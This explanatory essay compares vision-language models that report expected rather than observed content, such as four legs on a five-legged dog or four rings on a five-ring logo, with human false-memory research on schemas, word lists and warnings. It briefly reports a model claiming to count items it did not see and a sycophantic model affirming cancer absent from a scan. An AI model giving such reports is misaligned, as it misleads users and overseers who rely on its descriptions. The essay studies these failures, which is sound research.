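# When AI systems report what they expect rather than what they observe

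## Priors, evidence and reports of observation

People and AI systems sometimes report that a scene, picture or document contains what others of its kind usually contain, when it does not. Psychologists have studied this error in human memory for about a century, and AI researchers now study a similar one in models that answer questions about pictures and texts.

The psychologists Brewer and Treyens (1981) had people wait briefly in an office, then asked them in another room to recall what the office contained. Some remembered books or filing cabinets that were not there. In *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, Brewer and Nakamura (1984) attribute this error to people's general knowledge of offices.

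Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five AI models pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg, such as five-legged dogs, and asked how many legs each animal had. The models nearly always gave the normal number.

In both cases an expectation supplied the answer. The *prior* is what a person or model expects before looking at an input, learned from past experience or training data. The *evidence* is whatever in that input bears on the question, such as the legs in this picture or the entries in this log. Psychologists use the word *schema* for organised knowledge of what usually goes together in a kind of place, event or object. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, whose 1932 book inspired most later work on the idea, defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Brewer and Nakamura interpret Bartlett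 as saying that the mind abstracts schemas from many particular instances and that they operate outside awareness. A person whose office schema supplies the books may therefore notice nothing odd about the memory.

An *observation report* is a statement presented as describing what an input contains, rather than as a best guess about the world. "The log shows no failed logins" is an observation report, and "there were probably no failed logins" is a guess. A *prior-driven report* is an observation report that follows the prior when the evidence is missing or supports a different conclusion.

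### Bayes' rule and the five-legged dog

Following a prior is often the right thing to do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when. For a dog that has either four legs or five, it reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{four}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{five}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{four})}{P(\text{five})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{four})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{five})}$$

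The left side is the odds after seeing the image. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is how likely this image would be if the dog had four legs, divided by how likely it would be if the dog had five.

Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than five. An image seems to show five, and such an image is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The ratio is not higher because a tail, a shadow or another dog's leg can look like a fifth leg. Dividing 10,000 by 100 gives odds of 100 to 1 for four legs, or a probability of about 99%. The image has raised the probability of five legs from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, but four is still the better bet.

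A sharper picture shifts the odds towards five legs. If the image favours five over four by 10,000 to 1, the odds are even, and if it favours five by a million to 1, they are 100 to 1 for five. Vo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear, so "four" is probably a bad guess for a careful viewer as well as a wrong answer. The prior also depends on the setting. People seldom ask how many legs an ordinary dog has, so a viewer who is asked should be a little suspicious.

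With the original numbers, "probably four" is a sound guess, but "I counted four" is a false report, because a count of the legs visible in the picture would have come to five. A reader who already knows that dogs have four legs wants only the evidence from the report, to combine with that knowledge. If the reader treats "I counted four" as a fresh count, worth 100 to 1 in favour of four, multiplying by the prior gives a million to 1, when the correct figure is 100 to 1. The reader has used the prior twice and hasn't been told about the apparent fifth leg, which might have made them look again.

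Expectation and observation are easy to confuse because ordinary questions can be read in more than one way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists several things that a question about an uncertain quantity can ask for, including a belief, a degree of confidence and a best guess. "How many legs does this animal have?" can also ask what the picture shows. If a model answers "four" and the picture shows a different number, the answer could still be defended as a guess about the animal.

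That defence fails once the model describes counting. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B a picture of a car whose Audi logo had five rings instead of four. In its written reasoning, the model named the brand, wrote "1, 2, 3, 4" and concluded that there were four rings. It answered four in all ten runs.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

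A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. Its vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In many designs, a small additional network then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so that the picture and question form one sequence of *tokens*, the units the model processes. Other designs, such as Llama-3.2-Vision, bring the image in through dedicated layers, as *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The language model mixes information among the tokens layer by layer, then scores every possible next token, including "four" and "five". It outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The strong expectations come largely from the language part. Developers either train it on text alone and attach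 the vision encoder afterwards or, as Vo and colleagues note, train on a mixture of text and images from the start. Either way, the model learns from an enormous amount of text in which dogs have four legs and the Adidas logo has three stripes. The final scores don't show whether support for "four" came from the image or from that training, so the model can output "I see four legs" in either case.

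### Testing a report by changing the input

The wording of a report is thus poor evidence of where its content came from. Zhang and colleagues later edited their model's weights so that it counted visible items one by one instead of relying on the typical number. Six of seven runs then reported five rings. The seventh also described tracing each ring individually, but reported six.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a system is reporting what it observes. All five models in the study by Vo and colleagues gave correct counts on the unaltered pictures, but a system that identified the animal and never looked at its legs would have done the same. It is more useful to know whether the report would have changed if the input had.

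*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests that question by pairing ordinary pictures with *counterfactual images*, which are altered to contradict common knowledge. The ordinary version checks whether the model can answer the question at all. The researchers classify each answer about the altered version as correct, matching the prior, or other, and the share that match the prior is the *prior-following error rate*. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 46.7% of questions about the altered pictures correctly and gave the answer that matched the prior to 51.3%. The remaining 2% were other mistakes. This was a stress test in which the prompts stated what is normally true before asking the question, so the figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday use.

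A model can clearly pass or fail a test of whether its answers follow changes to an image. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B answered "stroller" when asked what a woman was pushing. After the researchers erased the stroller from the photograph, it chose "none". *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that does part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Changing colours in 512 test pictures altered the right answer in 86% of cases, but the model's answer changed in about 6%.

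A good test also includes edits that should not change the answer, since a report that changes with every edit is no more useful than one that never changes. *Vis2State* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to test programs that solve visual puzzles from a recorded state of the puzzle. On one of its two puzzle sets, the programs gave the new correct answer after 93.5% of the edits that should have changed the answer, and kept the old answer after 98.5% of the edits that should not have.

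The test has a practical limit because an *overseer* (a person or system that relies on a report to judge whether an AI or a process is behaving acceptably) usually has only one version of the log or picture. The overseer can check how a model behaves on similar inputs with planted changes, but has to infer from the results how far to trust the report at hand.

### Errors with other causes

A report of an observation can be wrong for several reasons, and the usual classifications do not separate them. *HalluScope* (2026), for example, classifies errors by what they are about, so it labels any wrong count of what is in a picture a perception error, whatever its cause.

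Sometimes the model cannot make out the input. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to count the black squares in a grid that contained 58. Each image token covered an area larger than one square, and the answers over ten runs scattered between 52 and 64. Grids have no commonly known number of black squares, so the errors did not cluster around one answer. With a finer version of the image, the model counted 58 every time.

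Poor perception and a strong prior often work together. When the same researchers showed the model a five-legged wolf, it answered four legs in all ten runs. With the finer image and no other change, it answered five in every run. The model seems to have had too little detail in the original image to count the legs, so it relied on its prior. The finer image didn't change the model's answers about the Audi rings, which makes the rings a better example of a prior overriding available evidence.

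Inventing facts about the world is a different failure. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes "Xylenin" as a drug, when no such drug exists. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this type of error confabulation and suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot access it. The model that miscounts the dog's legs has the relevant knowledge, that dogs have four legs, but wrongly presents it as a description of the picture.

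A report driven by a model's priors can look like a lie, but lying requires believing one thing and stating another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes football linesmen who do their best but sometimes misjudge an offside, and a referee who wrongly believes that they have taken bribes and make their calls according to which team they want to win. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found that models shown a blue banana carried information about the blue in their internal activity even when they answered "yellow". But a model can carry that information without believing that the banana is blue, and its priors can pull it towards "yellow" without any aim of misleading anyone.

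A model may also simply agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In another example from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, a user asks whether the cancer in a scan is very serious, and the model replies that it is, although the scan shows no cancer. The false content comes from the question, and a neutral question removes it. Vo and colleagues used neutral questions because earlier tests had often put the false statement in the question.

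### When the expectation is right

A driver sees a red octagonal sign through a wet windscreen and can make out the letters S, T and P, but the third letter is a smear. The driver reads the word as "STOP", and is right to. Someone who refused to use expectations in this way would be worse at reading signs, handwriting and bad photocopies, and at understanding speech in a noisy room.

Bayes' rule supports the driver, because as an input gets worse, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the evidence changes the odds less. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives the limiting case, in which the model's representation of the image carries no information about the answer and the correct probability is just the prior. In the dog example, a completely blurred picture leaves the odds at 10,000 to 1 in favour of four.

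Models appear to follow something close to this rule. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four fairly small models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a text passage that supported different answers. They blurred the pictures and scrambled the passages by varying amounts. Blurring moved the models' preferences towards the passage, and scrambling moved them towards the picture. The researchers then wrote Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition (with base-10 logarithms, the dog example becomes 4 − 2 = 2):

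$$\text{log-odds of the answer} = \text{prior} + \beta_T \times \text{text evidence} + \beta_V \times \text{image evidence}$$

Barua and colleagues measured the prior by asking the question without either source, and each kind of evidence by supplying only that source. The weights β allow a model to give text or images more or less influence than an ideal reasoner would. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then used them to predict cases where both were damaged. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A rule under which the model follows its more confident source accounted for only 45 to 61%.

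This study tested conflicts between a passage and a picture, so it is only indirect evidence about conflicts between a picture and general knowledge. It does suggest that such models answer by weighing all the information available to them, including their priors. A good guess should be made this way, but there is reason to doubt an answer made this way when the model words it as an observation.

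The driver's reading of the sign has the same problem if the task changes. An inspector looking for misprinted signs needs to know that the third letter is illegible, and "the sign says STOP" leaves that out. "I can read S, T and P, and it is almost certainly a stop sign" works for both the driver and the inspector because it separates the observation from the guess.

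## Experiments on people who recall what was not there

Brewer and Treyens put people in much the same position as the sign inspector. They asked people what a particular office contained, and knowing what offices usually contain was not enough to answer.

### The office without books

Brewer and Treyens set up a room to look like a graduate student's office. They left out some things that such offices nearly always have, including books, and added some that are rarely found there, including a skull. When each participant arrived for the experiment, the experimenter asked them to wait in the office. After 35 seconds the experimenter returned, took the participant to another room and asked them to list in writing everything in the office. Participants didn't know they would be tested, so they had no reason to study the room while waiting.

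Thirty people wrote such lists. Twenty-nine listed the desk and eight listed the skull, both of which were there. Nine listed books, although there were none. This is called *schema-consistent false recall*, which means remembering an item that was absent but usually belongs in such a setting.

Other people rated how likely each object was to appear in such an office. The visitors generally remembered an object better the more expected it was, as Quent et al. (2022) note in a later study of memory for objects in a virtual kitchen.

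Brewer and Treyens considered five ways in which an office schema could affect the lists. It could direct attention and so influence which objects enter memory. It could provide a framework for retaining what a person saw. It could add content that mixes with the memory of the room. It could guide recall, as when someone thinks of the desk and then of what usually stands on desks. Or it could influence what people choose to mention, since few would report that an office has a ceiling.

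People's recall of books that were not in the room is the clearest evidence that the schema adds content, because better attention, storage or search can only bring back what was there. People may recall expected objects better because the schema guides their search of memory, but they would also do so if they had paid more attention to those objects or if the schema had helped preserve them. It is harder to rule out that people listed books without remembering any, simply to give a full description. Experiments with word lists test that possibility better.

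### Lists that point to a missing word

People expect to find dozens of objects in an office, so they can make many different errors when recalling one. The psychologist James Deese found a way to predict a single error. In 1959 he published a study of 36 word lists. Each contained the 12 words that people most often associate with another word, but left out that word itself. The list for "needle" included "thread", "pin", "sewing" and "haystack". Researchers now call the missing word the *critical lure*.

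Some of Deese's lists reliably led people to recall the lure, while others never did. To find out why, Deese asked a separate group what each list word brought to mind. The more often a list's words made this group think of the lure, the more often the first group falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87. The list for "butterfly" produced no false recalls. Its words do not make people think of "butterfly", although "butterfly" makes people think of them.

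Few researchers noticed Deese's method until Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). They read six of his most effective lists aloud to 36 students, about one word every second and a half. After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also recalled the critical lure after 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list.

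The students then took a recognition test, rating each word from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old", where "old" meant that the word had been on a list.

| Type of word | Judged old | Judged old and "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not on a list | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not on a list | 2% | close to 0% |

The test had two weaknesses. The students had already tried to recall every list, and each lure came after several related words on the test sheet, which may have brought it to mind. A second experiment with 30 other students removed both problems. Roediger and McDermott made longer lists. The list for "sleep" contained bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn and drowsy. The students recalled half of the lists straight away and did arithmetic after the others.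 A shuffled recognition test at the end also included words from lists they had never heard.

False recall rose to 55%, while the students correctly recalled 47% of the words from the middle of the lists. For lists they had not tried to recall, they recognised 65% of the words they had heard and 72% of the lures. They accepted only 16% of the lures when they had not heard the related list, so hearing the related words caused most of the false recognition.

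Writing down a lure also seemed to strengthen the error. The students later "recognised" 93% of the lures they had falsely recalled, against 65% of those they had not recalled. Some of that difference may have predated the recall test, since a lure that feels familiar is more likely to turn up in both tests. But students also falsely recognised more lures from lists they had recalled than from lists followed by arithmetic (81% against 72%), and the lists they recalled were chosen at random.

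These rates come from lists designed to mislead. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that they differed greatly in how often they produced false memories. The 40% and 55% figures show how strong the effect can be, but not how often people misremember ordinary lists.

### Events that follow a script

People also have expectations about the order of events. A *script* is a person's general knowledge of a routine, such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a doctor. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) first checked that people share such knowledge by asking 33 students to list what people generally do at a restaurant. The students mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were unique to one student.

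The researchers then wrote short stories that left out parts of each routine. In one, John goes to the doctor and checks in with the receptionist. In another, Bill goes to the dentist, but no receptionist appears. Eighteen students each read 18 such stories and tried to recall them after 20 minutes, word for word where they could. When students had read only one story about a routine, 19% of the actions they recalled were parts of the routine that the story had left out. The share was 31% with two stories about the same routine and 28% with three.

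The 19% is the best measure of what the script contributed. A student who had read about both John and Bill could confuse the two stories and recall John's receptionist as part of Bill's, which would be a real memory attached to the wrong person. In another experiment, Bower and colleagues presented some actions out of their usual order, and readers tended to put them back in the familiar sequence.

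### Are people only guessing?

Someone who remembers little of an office may reason that offices have books, and write "books" because the experimenter seems to want a full list. If so, the error is in the report, not the memory. Asking people which items they guessed can help correct this kind of error, but not a false memory, because the person can't tell it from a real one.

The word-list results are hard to explain as guesses. Roediger and McDermott had told the students not to guess, and the students mostly complied, wrongly recalling words other than the lure after only 14% of the lists. On the recognition test, the students judged one word at a time, so they had no incomplete description to fill in for a reader. They were still sure that they had heard more than half of the lures.

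In the second experiment, Roediger and McDermott also asked what the recognition felt like. Students marked a word "remember" if they vividly remembered hearing it, such as how the speaker's voice sounded or what they were thinking then. They marked it "know" if they were certain it had been on the list but could not relive hearing it. For lists they had recalled, students gave "remember" answers for 72% of the lures they accepted, the same share as for words they had heard. For lists followed by arithmetic, the shares were 53% for lures and 63% for words they had heard. Researchers had expected false recognition to produce mostly "know" answers, as it had in earlier studies.

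Students usually wrote the lure near the end of their recall, with only 2% of the lures in the first fifth of what they wrote and 63% in the last fifth. Lures may feel weaker than other memories, or writing down "bed" and "tired" may help to produce "sleep". One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to suggest a missing word, and she never recalled a lure. Roediger and McDermott replaced her results with those of another student. But the illusion was still strong in informal demonstrations with graduate students who knew about the trick.

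The "remember" answers may also be partly true. A student who thought of "sleep" while listening to the list could later recall that thought and mistake it for the speaker's voice. The student would then sincerely but falsely report that the speaker said "sleep".

Scenes leave more room for guessing. *Recollections of things schematic* (Lampinen et al., 2001) repeated the office experiment and added the choice between "remember" and "know". Objects that did not belong in an office were especially likely to get "remember" answers. Typical office objects got more "know" answers, whether or not they had been in the room, according to Lew and Howe's summary of the study in *Out of Place, Out of Mind* (2016). A vague sense that there were books is much closer to a guess than a memory of their covers would be, so some of the nine people who listed books in the original study may well have been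 guessing.

In their second experiment, Lampinen et al. tested some participants in the same session and others 48 hours later. False "remember" answers were far more common after the delay, especially among people who had not been trying to learn the room. A vivid account given two days after an event is therefore weaker evidence than the same account given immediately.

### Objects remembered in their usual place

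Lew and Howe designed experiments to separate guesses from false memories of a scene. They showed 40 students photographs of a kitchen, a bathroom, a living room and an office for 12 seconds each. Some objects were in their usual places and others were not. One kitchen, for example, had a teapot on a stool. Half a minute later the students saw a second photograph of the room and said whether each of several objects was in the same place as before.

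Sometimes the teapot had moved to the work surface, where teapots usually stand, and sometimes to another odd place, such as the foot-shelf of a table. The right answer was "no" in both cases. Students answered correctly about 50 to 60% of the time when an object like this had moved to its usual place, and about 70 to 80% of the time when it had moved to another odd place.

Guessing could explain this difference, as Lew and Howe acknowledge. Suppose that in both cases students remember the original position half of the time and guess otherwise. If the new position is odd, they guess "yes" and "no" equally often, so half of their guesses are right and they score 50% + 25% = 75%. If the new position is the usual one, they always guess "yes", so all of their guesses are wrong and they score 50%.

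So the second experiment removed the yes-or-no question. Another 32 students saw the photographs, then an empty version of each room beside a row of small pictures of objects. They picked the objects they remembered and dragged each one to where it had been. If guessing alone explained the results, true memory for position should be equally good for every kind of object.

Students were about 14 percentage points more likely to recognise kitchen objects in odd places, such as a teapot on a stool, than kitchen objects in their usual places. But they were about 14 points less likely to put the oddly placed objects back correctly than objects that did not belong in a kitchen, such as a doll. Of the 59 oddly placed kitchen objects that students put back in the wrong place, 48 went to a usual place for that object, such as the work surface for the teapot. In a repeat with 32 new students, the figure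 was 43 out of 52.

Lew and Howe's explanation is that seeing a misplaced teapot also brings its usual position to mind, and the two positions then compete in memory. A doll has no usual place in a kitchen, so nothing competes with the position where it was seen. The direction of the errors doesn't prove this, because a student who was only guessing would also put the teapot on the work surface. Students' lower accuracy with the teapot than with the doll is better evidence, although guessing probably affected that comparison too, since students also "recognised" 23% of the typical objects that had never been in the photograph, against 4% of the odd ones.

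*Where was the toaster* (2022) reports that when people's memory for objects from different rooms failed, they were more likely to fill in the answer from general knowledge than to guess, particularly if the object had not mattered for what they were doing at the time. The result does not establish whether people experienced these filled-in answers as memories.

Lew and Howe also found that expectations can make memory look better than it is. They asked 12 people who had not taken the memory test to put each object where it usually goes. For seven objects, including the fruit bowl and the television, most of them chose the place used in the photographs. A student could therefore appear to remember the fruit bowl on the table without having noticed it. Steyvers and Hemmer point out in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments* (2012) that people can infer many everyday details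 like this. In the main experiment, people had seemed fairly good at placing objects that had been in their usual positions. But when Lew and Howe dropped the seven easily guessed objects and combined the results of both placement experiments, people placed the remaining objects that had been in their usual positions no better than misplaced ones, and about 14 points worse than objects that did not belong in the room.

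### How word lists differ from scenes

The word lists and the office both lead people to report something that was absent, but people know what to expect of an office before they look around, whereas they come to expect "sleep" only as they hear one related word after another. All 15 words on the list suggest the same missing word, while a desk and a chair only loosely suggest books. This may be why the lists produce such high rates of false recall within minutes, even in people who are trying hard to be accurate.

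The lists also produce more convincing false memories. Students often reported vividly remembering hearing the lure, while visitors to the office more often found the absent objects merely familiar, at least until some time had passed. The "remember" answers from word lists are therefore not evidence that the visitors could picture the books.

Roediger and McDermott nevertheless thought that the two errors might have a common cause. A list of words about sleep has a coherent theme, as an office does, and "sleep" is the word most typical of that theme. In both kinds of experiment, the researchers had also removed something that would normally be there. A person listing things connected with sleep would almost certainly include the word itself.

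### Why odd objects are often remembered better

Brewer and Treyens found better memory for expected objects, but several later studies of rooms found better memory for out-of-place ones. Part of the reason is that people look at an out-of-place object sooner and for longer, which *Memory for the usual* (2022) links to better memory for it afterwards. The effect depends on contrast, as with a potato in a list of fruits, and Lew and Howe note that it shrinks if a large share of the objects are odd.

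People also need a stronger memory of an odd object than of an expected one before they report it. Someone who doesn't clearly remember a doll in the kitchen can reason that they would have noticed it, and conclude that it wasn't there. This helps to explain why Lew and Howe's students wrongly accepted so few odd objects. People report expected objects more readily, whether or not the objects were there.

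The type of test affects which objects seem to be remembered better. In free recall, a person who thinks through the usual contents of an office will think of the desk but not the skull. When the experimenter names an object, the person no longer has to search for it, so the extra attention they gave the skull can improve their result. A test that counts only correct "yes" answers also favours expected objects, because people guess "yes" more often about them.

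Even in recognition tests, people sometimes remember expected objects better than odd ones. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 138 students. Each student looked at scenes that each contained one added object, such as a tennis ball or a bear on a tennis court, and rated how expected or surprising it was. Later they recognised the expected objects better, even though the wrong options on the test also fitted scenes they had seen. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the expected objects helped students find the right memory, because a tennis ball, unlike a bear, brings a tennis court to mind. Surprising objects may also have been less striking because half of the scenes were designed to contain one.

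The students did better with surprising objects when asked whether each object had seemed expected or surprising when they first saw it. Accuracy was highest for very expected and very surprising objects and lowest for those in between. Quent et al. found the same U-shaped pattern in memory for the positions of objects in their virtual kitchen. Surprise also helps people remember events when the surprise matters to the story. Bower and colleagues found that readers remembered an interruption that affected a character's goal better than the routine actions around it.

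## Why people do it, and what reduces it

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people report expected items that were absent. People may think of a related item and mistake the thought for a memory. They may remember the general meaning of an experience after forgetting its details. Or they may combine an uncertain memory with their knowledge of what is usual, which causes some errors but makes them more accurate on average. All three could be partly true, and experiments that try to reduce the error help show how much each contributes.

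### Mistaking a thought for a memory

*Activation-monitoring theory* explains the error in two steps. A person who hears "bed", "rest" and "awake" is likely to think of "sleep", perhaps without noticing. Later, "sleep" comes to mind easily or seems familiar, and the person has to judge whether they heard the word or only thought of it. Psychologists call this judgement *source monitoring*, and when it fails, the person falsely remembers hearing the word.

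The theory fits Deese's finding that a list produces false recall when its words make people think of the lure. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (DRM stands for Deese, Roediger and McDermott), report that the strength of the association from the list words to the lure is the best predictor of false recall.

Checking where a memory came from takes more attention and time than thinking of a related word, so distraction should make the error more common. *The corrective effects of warning on false memories in the DRM paradigm* describes a test of this with 77 young adults. When their attention was divided while they studied the lists, they recalled fewer of the listed words and more of the lures, although the effect did not appear in a recognition test.

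In *Strategic Processes in False Recognition Memory*, Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004) varied how much time people had for checking. Students studied word lists and then judged test words one at a time, answering as soon as they heard a tone that sounded between 0.2 and 1.1 seconds after each word appeared. At the earliest tone, they could already tell studied words from unrelated words, but could hardly tell them from lures. With more time, they accepted more studied words and fewer lures. Activation-monitoring theory predicts this pattern if a word feels familiar almost immediately and checking takes longer.

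However, the thought of "sleep" doesn't simply stay active from the list until the test. *The roles of spreading activation and retrieval mode in producing false recognition* measured activation by how quickly people recognised the lure as a real word. The list sped up their responses only when the lure appeared about a second after the last list word, but false recognition occurred at every delay. The researchers concluded that trying to remember a list revives the associations among its words. If so, asking people about a list may help produce the false memory.

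### Keeping the gist and losing the details

According to *fuzzy-trace theory*, people store two records of an experience. A *verbatim trace* holds details, such as the sound of the speaker saying "bed", and a *gist trace* holds the general meaning, such as "words about sleep". Verbatim traces fade faster. Someone left with only the gist will tend to accept "sleep" as a word they heard, because it fits.

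Detailed memories can help people reject a wrong item. Someone who clearly remembers a man's green coat can reject the suggestion that it was blue. But *An Output-Bound Perspective on False Memories* (Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith, 2011) points out that remembering "bed" and "rest" from a list doesn't rule out that "sleep" was also on it. This may be one reason critical lures, which are related words that weren't on the list, are so hard to reject.

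If people remember the gist of a list longer than its individual words, false memories should outlast true ones. Koriat and colleagues report that people usually recall fewer list words as time passes, but falsely recall the lure about as often as before, or more often. People with amnesia remember less than other people, and they also falsely recognise fewer lures. *When True Recognition Suppresses False Recognition* attributes this to weaker memory for the gist of the list. A false memory of "sleep" therefore seems to require a fairly good memory of what the list was about.

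Most results with word lists fit either theory, because "sleep" is both the theme of its list and the word that the others bring to mind. Neither theory easily explains why people in some experiments falsely recognised invented words and abstract images, which have no established meanings or associations. *Global matching models* can explain these errors. In these models, a person compares a test item with everything in memory and adds up the similarities, so a new item can seem familiar because it slightly resembles many old ones. Coane and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily accounts for all the results.

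### Combining a memory with what is usual

Unlike activation-monitoring theory and fuzzy-trace theory, Bayesian accounts explain why it might be useful to remember in a way that causes these errors. They treat recall as an attempt to estimate what was there from a noisy memory and prior expectations.

Suppose someone tries to recall the length of a pear. If the lengths of pears and the errors in memory both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best estimate is a weighted average:

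$$\text{recalled length}=w\times\text{trace}+(1-w)\times\text{prior mean}$$

$$w=\frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance}+\text{noise variance}}$$

The *trace* is the length that memory alone suggests, and the *prior mean* is the average length of pears. The *prior variance* measures how much pears vary in length, and the *noise variance* measures how unreliable the trace is. The weight *w* on the trace is larger when pears vary a lot, because the average is then less useful, and smaller when the memory is poor.

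Suppose pears average 10 cm, with a prior variance of 4, and a person's memory trace of one pear suggests 16 cm. If the trace's noise variance is also 4, the trace gets a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 1/2, and the person recalls 13 cm. If the memory is worse, with a noise variance of 12, the weight falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 1/4, and the person recalls 11.5 cm.

Over many pears, this method reduces the average squared error, compared with relying on memory alone, from 4 to 2 for the better memory and from 12 to 3 for the worse one. But it increases the error for pears of unusual length. If a pear was 16 cm long and the noise variance is 4, the person will recall 13 cm on average, and the expected squared error rises from 4 to 10. At that noise level, the method improves recall for the roughly 92% of pears whose length is within about 3.5 cm of the average, and makes it worse for the rest.

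Whether an office contained books is a yes-or-no question, so the odds form of Bayes' rule applies instead. Here too, the poorer the memory of the shelves, the more the answer depends on the prior.

People's errors shift towards what is usual. In earlier experiments that Steyvers and Hemmer describe, people remembered the sizes of fruits and vegetables as closer to the typical size for each kind than they really were. They remembered artificial shapes, which they knew much less about, as closer to the average of all the shapes. Realistic expectations can also make up for a weaker memory. Older adults recalled ordinary grocery prices as well as younger adults did, although they usually do worse on memory tests.

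### Ordinary rooms and rooms with something missing

Steyvers and Hemmer argue that experiments on false memory give a misleading picture of expectations. Researchers remove the item that people most expect, such as books from an office, so the expectation can only cause errors. In everyday life, nearly all offices have books, so the same expectation is usually right.

One study used unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets to see how expectations work in ordinary settings. One group listed the objects they would expect in each kind of scene, without seeing a picture. Others looked at photographs for 2 or 10 seconds and later listed what they remembered. The error rate was 9% for objects that people generally expected in such a scene and 18% for objects they did not.

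The researchers also scored the first group's lists as if they were memories of the photographs. The first object a person named was in the photograph 85% of the time. Even after 16 guesses, more than 55% of the objects named were there. People who had never seen the pictures could therefore describe them fairly accurately.

Steyvers and Hemmer found one clear example of a missing expected object: a dining room had no tablecloth, but 19% of people remembered one. They contrast this with the 30% who wrongly recalled books in Brewer and Treyens's office. But each figure comes from a single object, so the difference could easily be due to the objects rather than to the use of natural scenes. The books may also have been unusual. When Steyvers and Hemmer showed people a picture of that office and asked what they could see, three people listed a book. Some of the original visitors may therefore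 have mistaken something else in the room for books, rather than misremembered what they saw.

Steyvers and Hemmer are right that the high error rates in false-memory experiments don't apply to everyday recall in general. But their own 9% figure is low largely because expected objects are usually present, so it doesn't show that people notice when one is missing. The tablecloth example suggests that they often don't. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular expected object was there needs the rate of false recall when that object is absent.

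The Bayesian account also predicts that people will be less likely to infer the most expected item from the rest after being warned that the experimenter may have removed it.

### Warnings

Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, compared three groups of people who studied lists of related words. They told one group nothing about false recognition, urged another to make as few false recognitions as possible, and explained to the third that people tend to "recognise" a related word that was missing from the list. Only the explanation reduced false recognition of the missing words, and the people who received it still made many errors.

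In *Attempting to avoid illusory memories*, McDermott and Roediger (1998) tried to make the error easier to avoid. They included the critical word in half of the lists, explained the illusion, and told people to pay careful attention to whether the word was there. They tested people on a single word immediately after each 15-word list. The warning weakened the illusion, but people were still poor at telling whether they had heard the critical word.

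A purely Bayesian account has trouble explaining this result. The participants knew about the illusion, so the theme of a list gave them little reason to infer that the critical word was on it. Their memories of the list were also only moments old. Activation-monitoring theory can explain the remaining errors more easily, because knowing about the illusion doesn't stop "bed" and "rest" from bringing "sleep" to mind.

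Warning people about the illusion before they hear a list has reduced it in several experiments, but warning them just before the test has usually done little. People warned before the list can try to work out the missing word and make a note that the speaker did not say it. By the time of the test they can no longer do this. Gerrie and Garry found that warnings before study also reduced false recognition of missing parts of a film.

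Even a warning before study may not help if the missing words are hard to identify. Heit and colleagues mixed the words from eight lists together, so people could not work through one theme at a time. The warned group said "old" less often than the unwarned group to lures, studied words and unrelated words. The warning made them more cautious, but no better at telling lures from studied words.

*Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories using a criterion warning* (Cooper, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compared two warnings given shortly before the test. One described the illusion and told people to avoid accepting the critical words. The other, a "criterion warning", told them to watch for words related to the theme of a list and reject them. The study used neutral lists and lists about unpleasant subjects such as danger, and analysed results from 162 people.

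| Warning before the test | False recognition of neutral lures | False recognition of unpleasant lures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% |
| Description of the illusion | 54% | 67% |
| Criterion warning | 41% | 53% |

The description of the illusion had no statistically significant effect, but the criterion warning did. In an earlier experiment by Miller and colleagues, a similar warning cut false recognition from 77% to 46%.

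It's less clear that the criterion warning helped people to remember. Someone can obey it by rejecting "sleep" because it fits the theme, without recalling whether the word was on the list. They would then also reject critical words that they had studied. Cooper and colleagues included such words, and after the criterion warning people accepted 69% of them instead of 75% for neutral lists, and 67% instead of 81% for unpleasant ones. These declines were not statistically significant and were smaller than the declines for lures. The warning may therefore have improved people's judgements a little as well as making them stricter.

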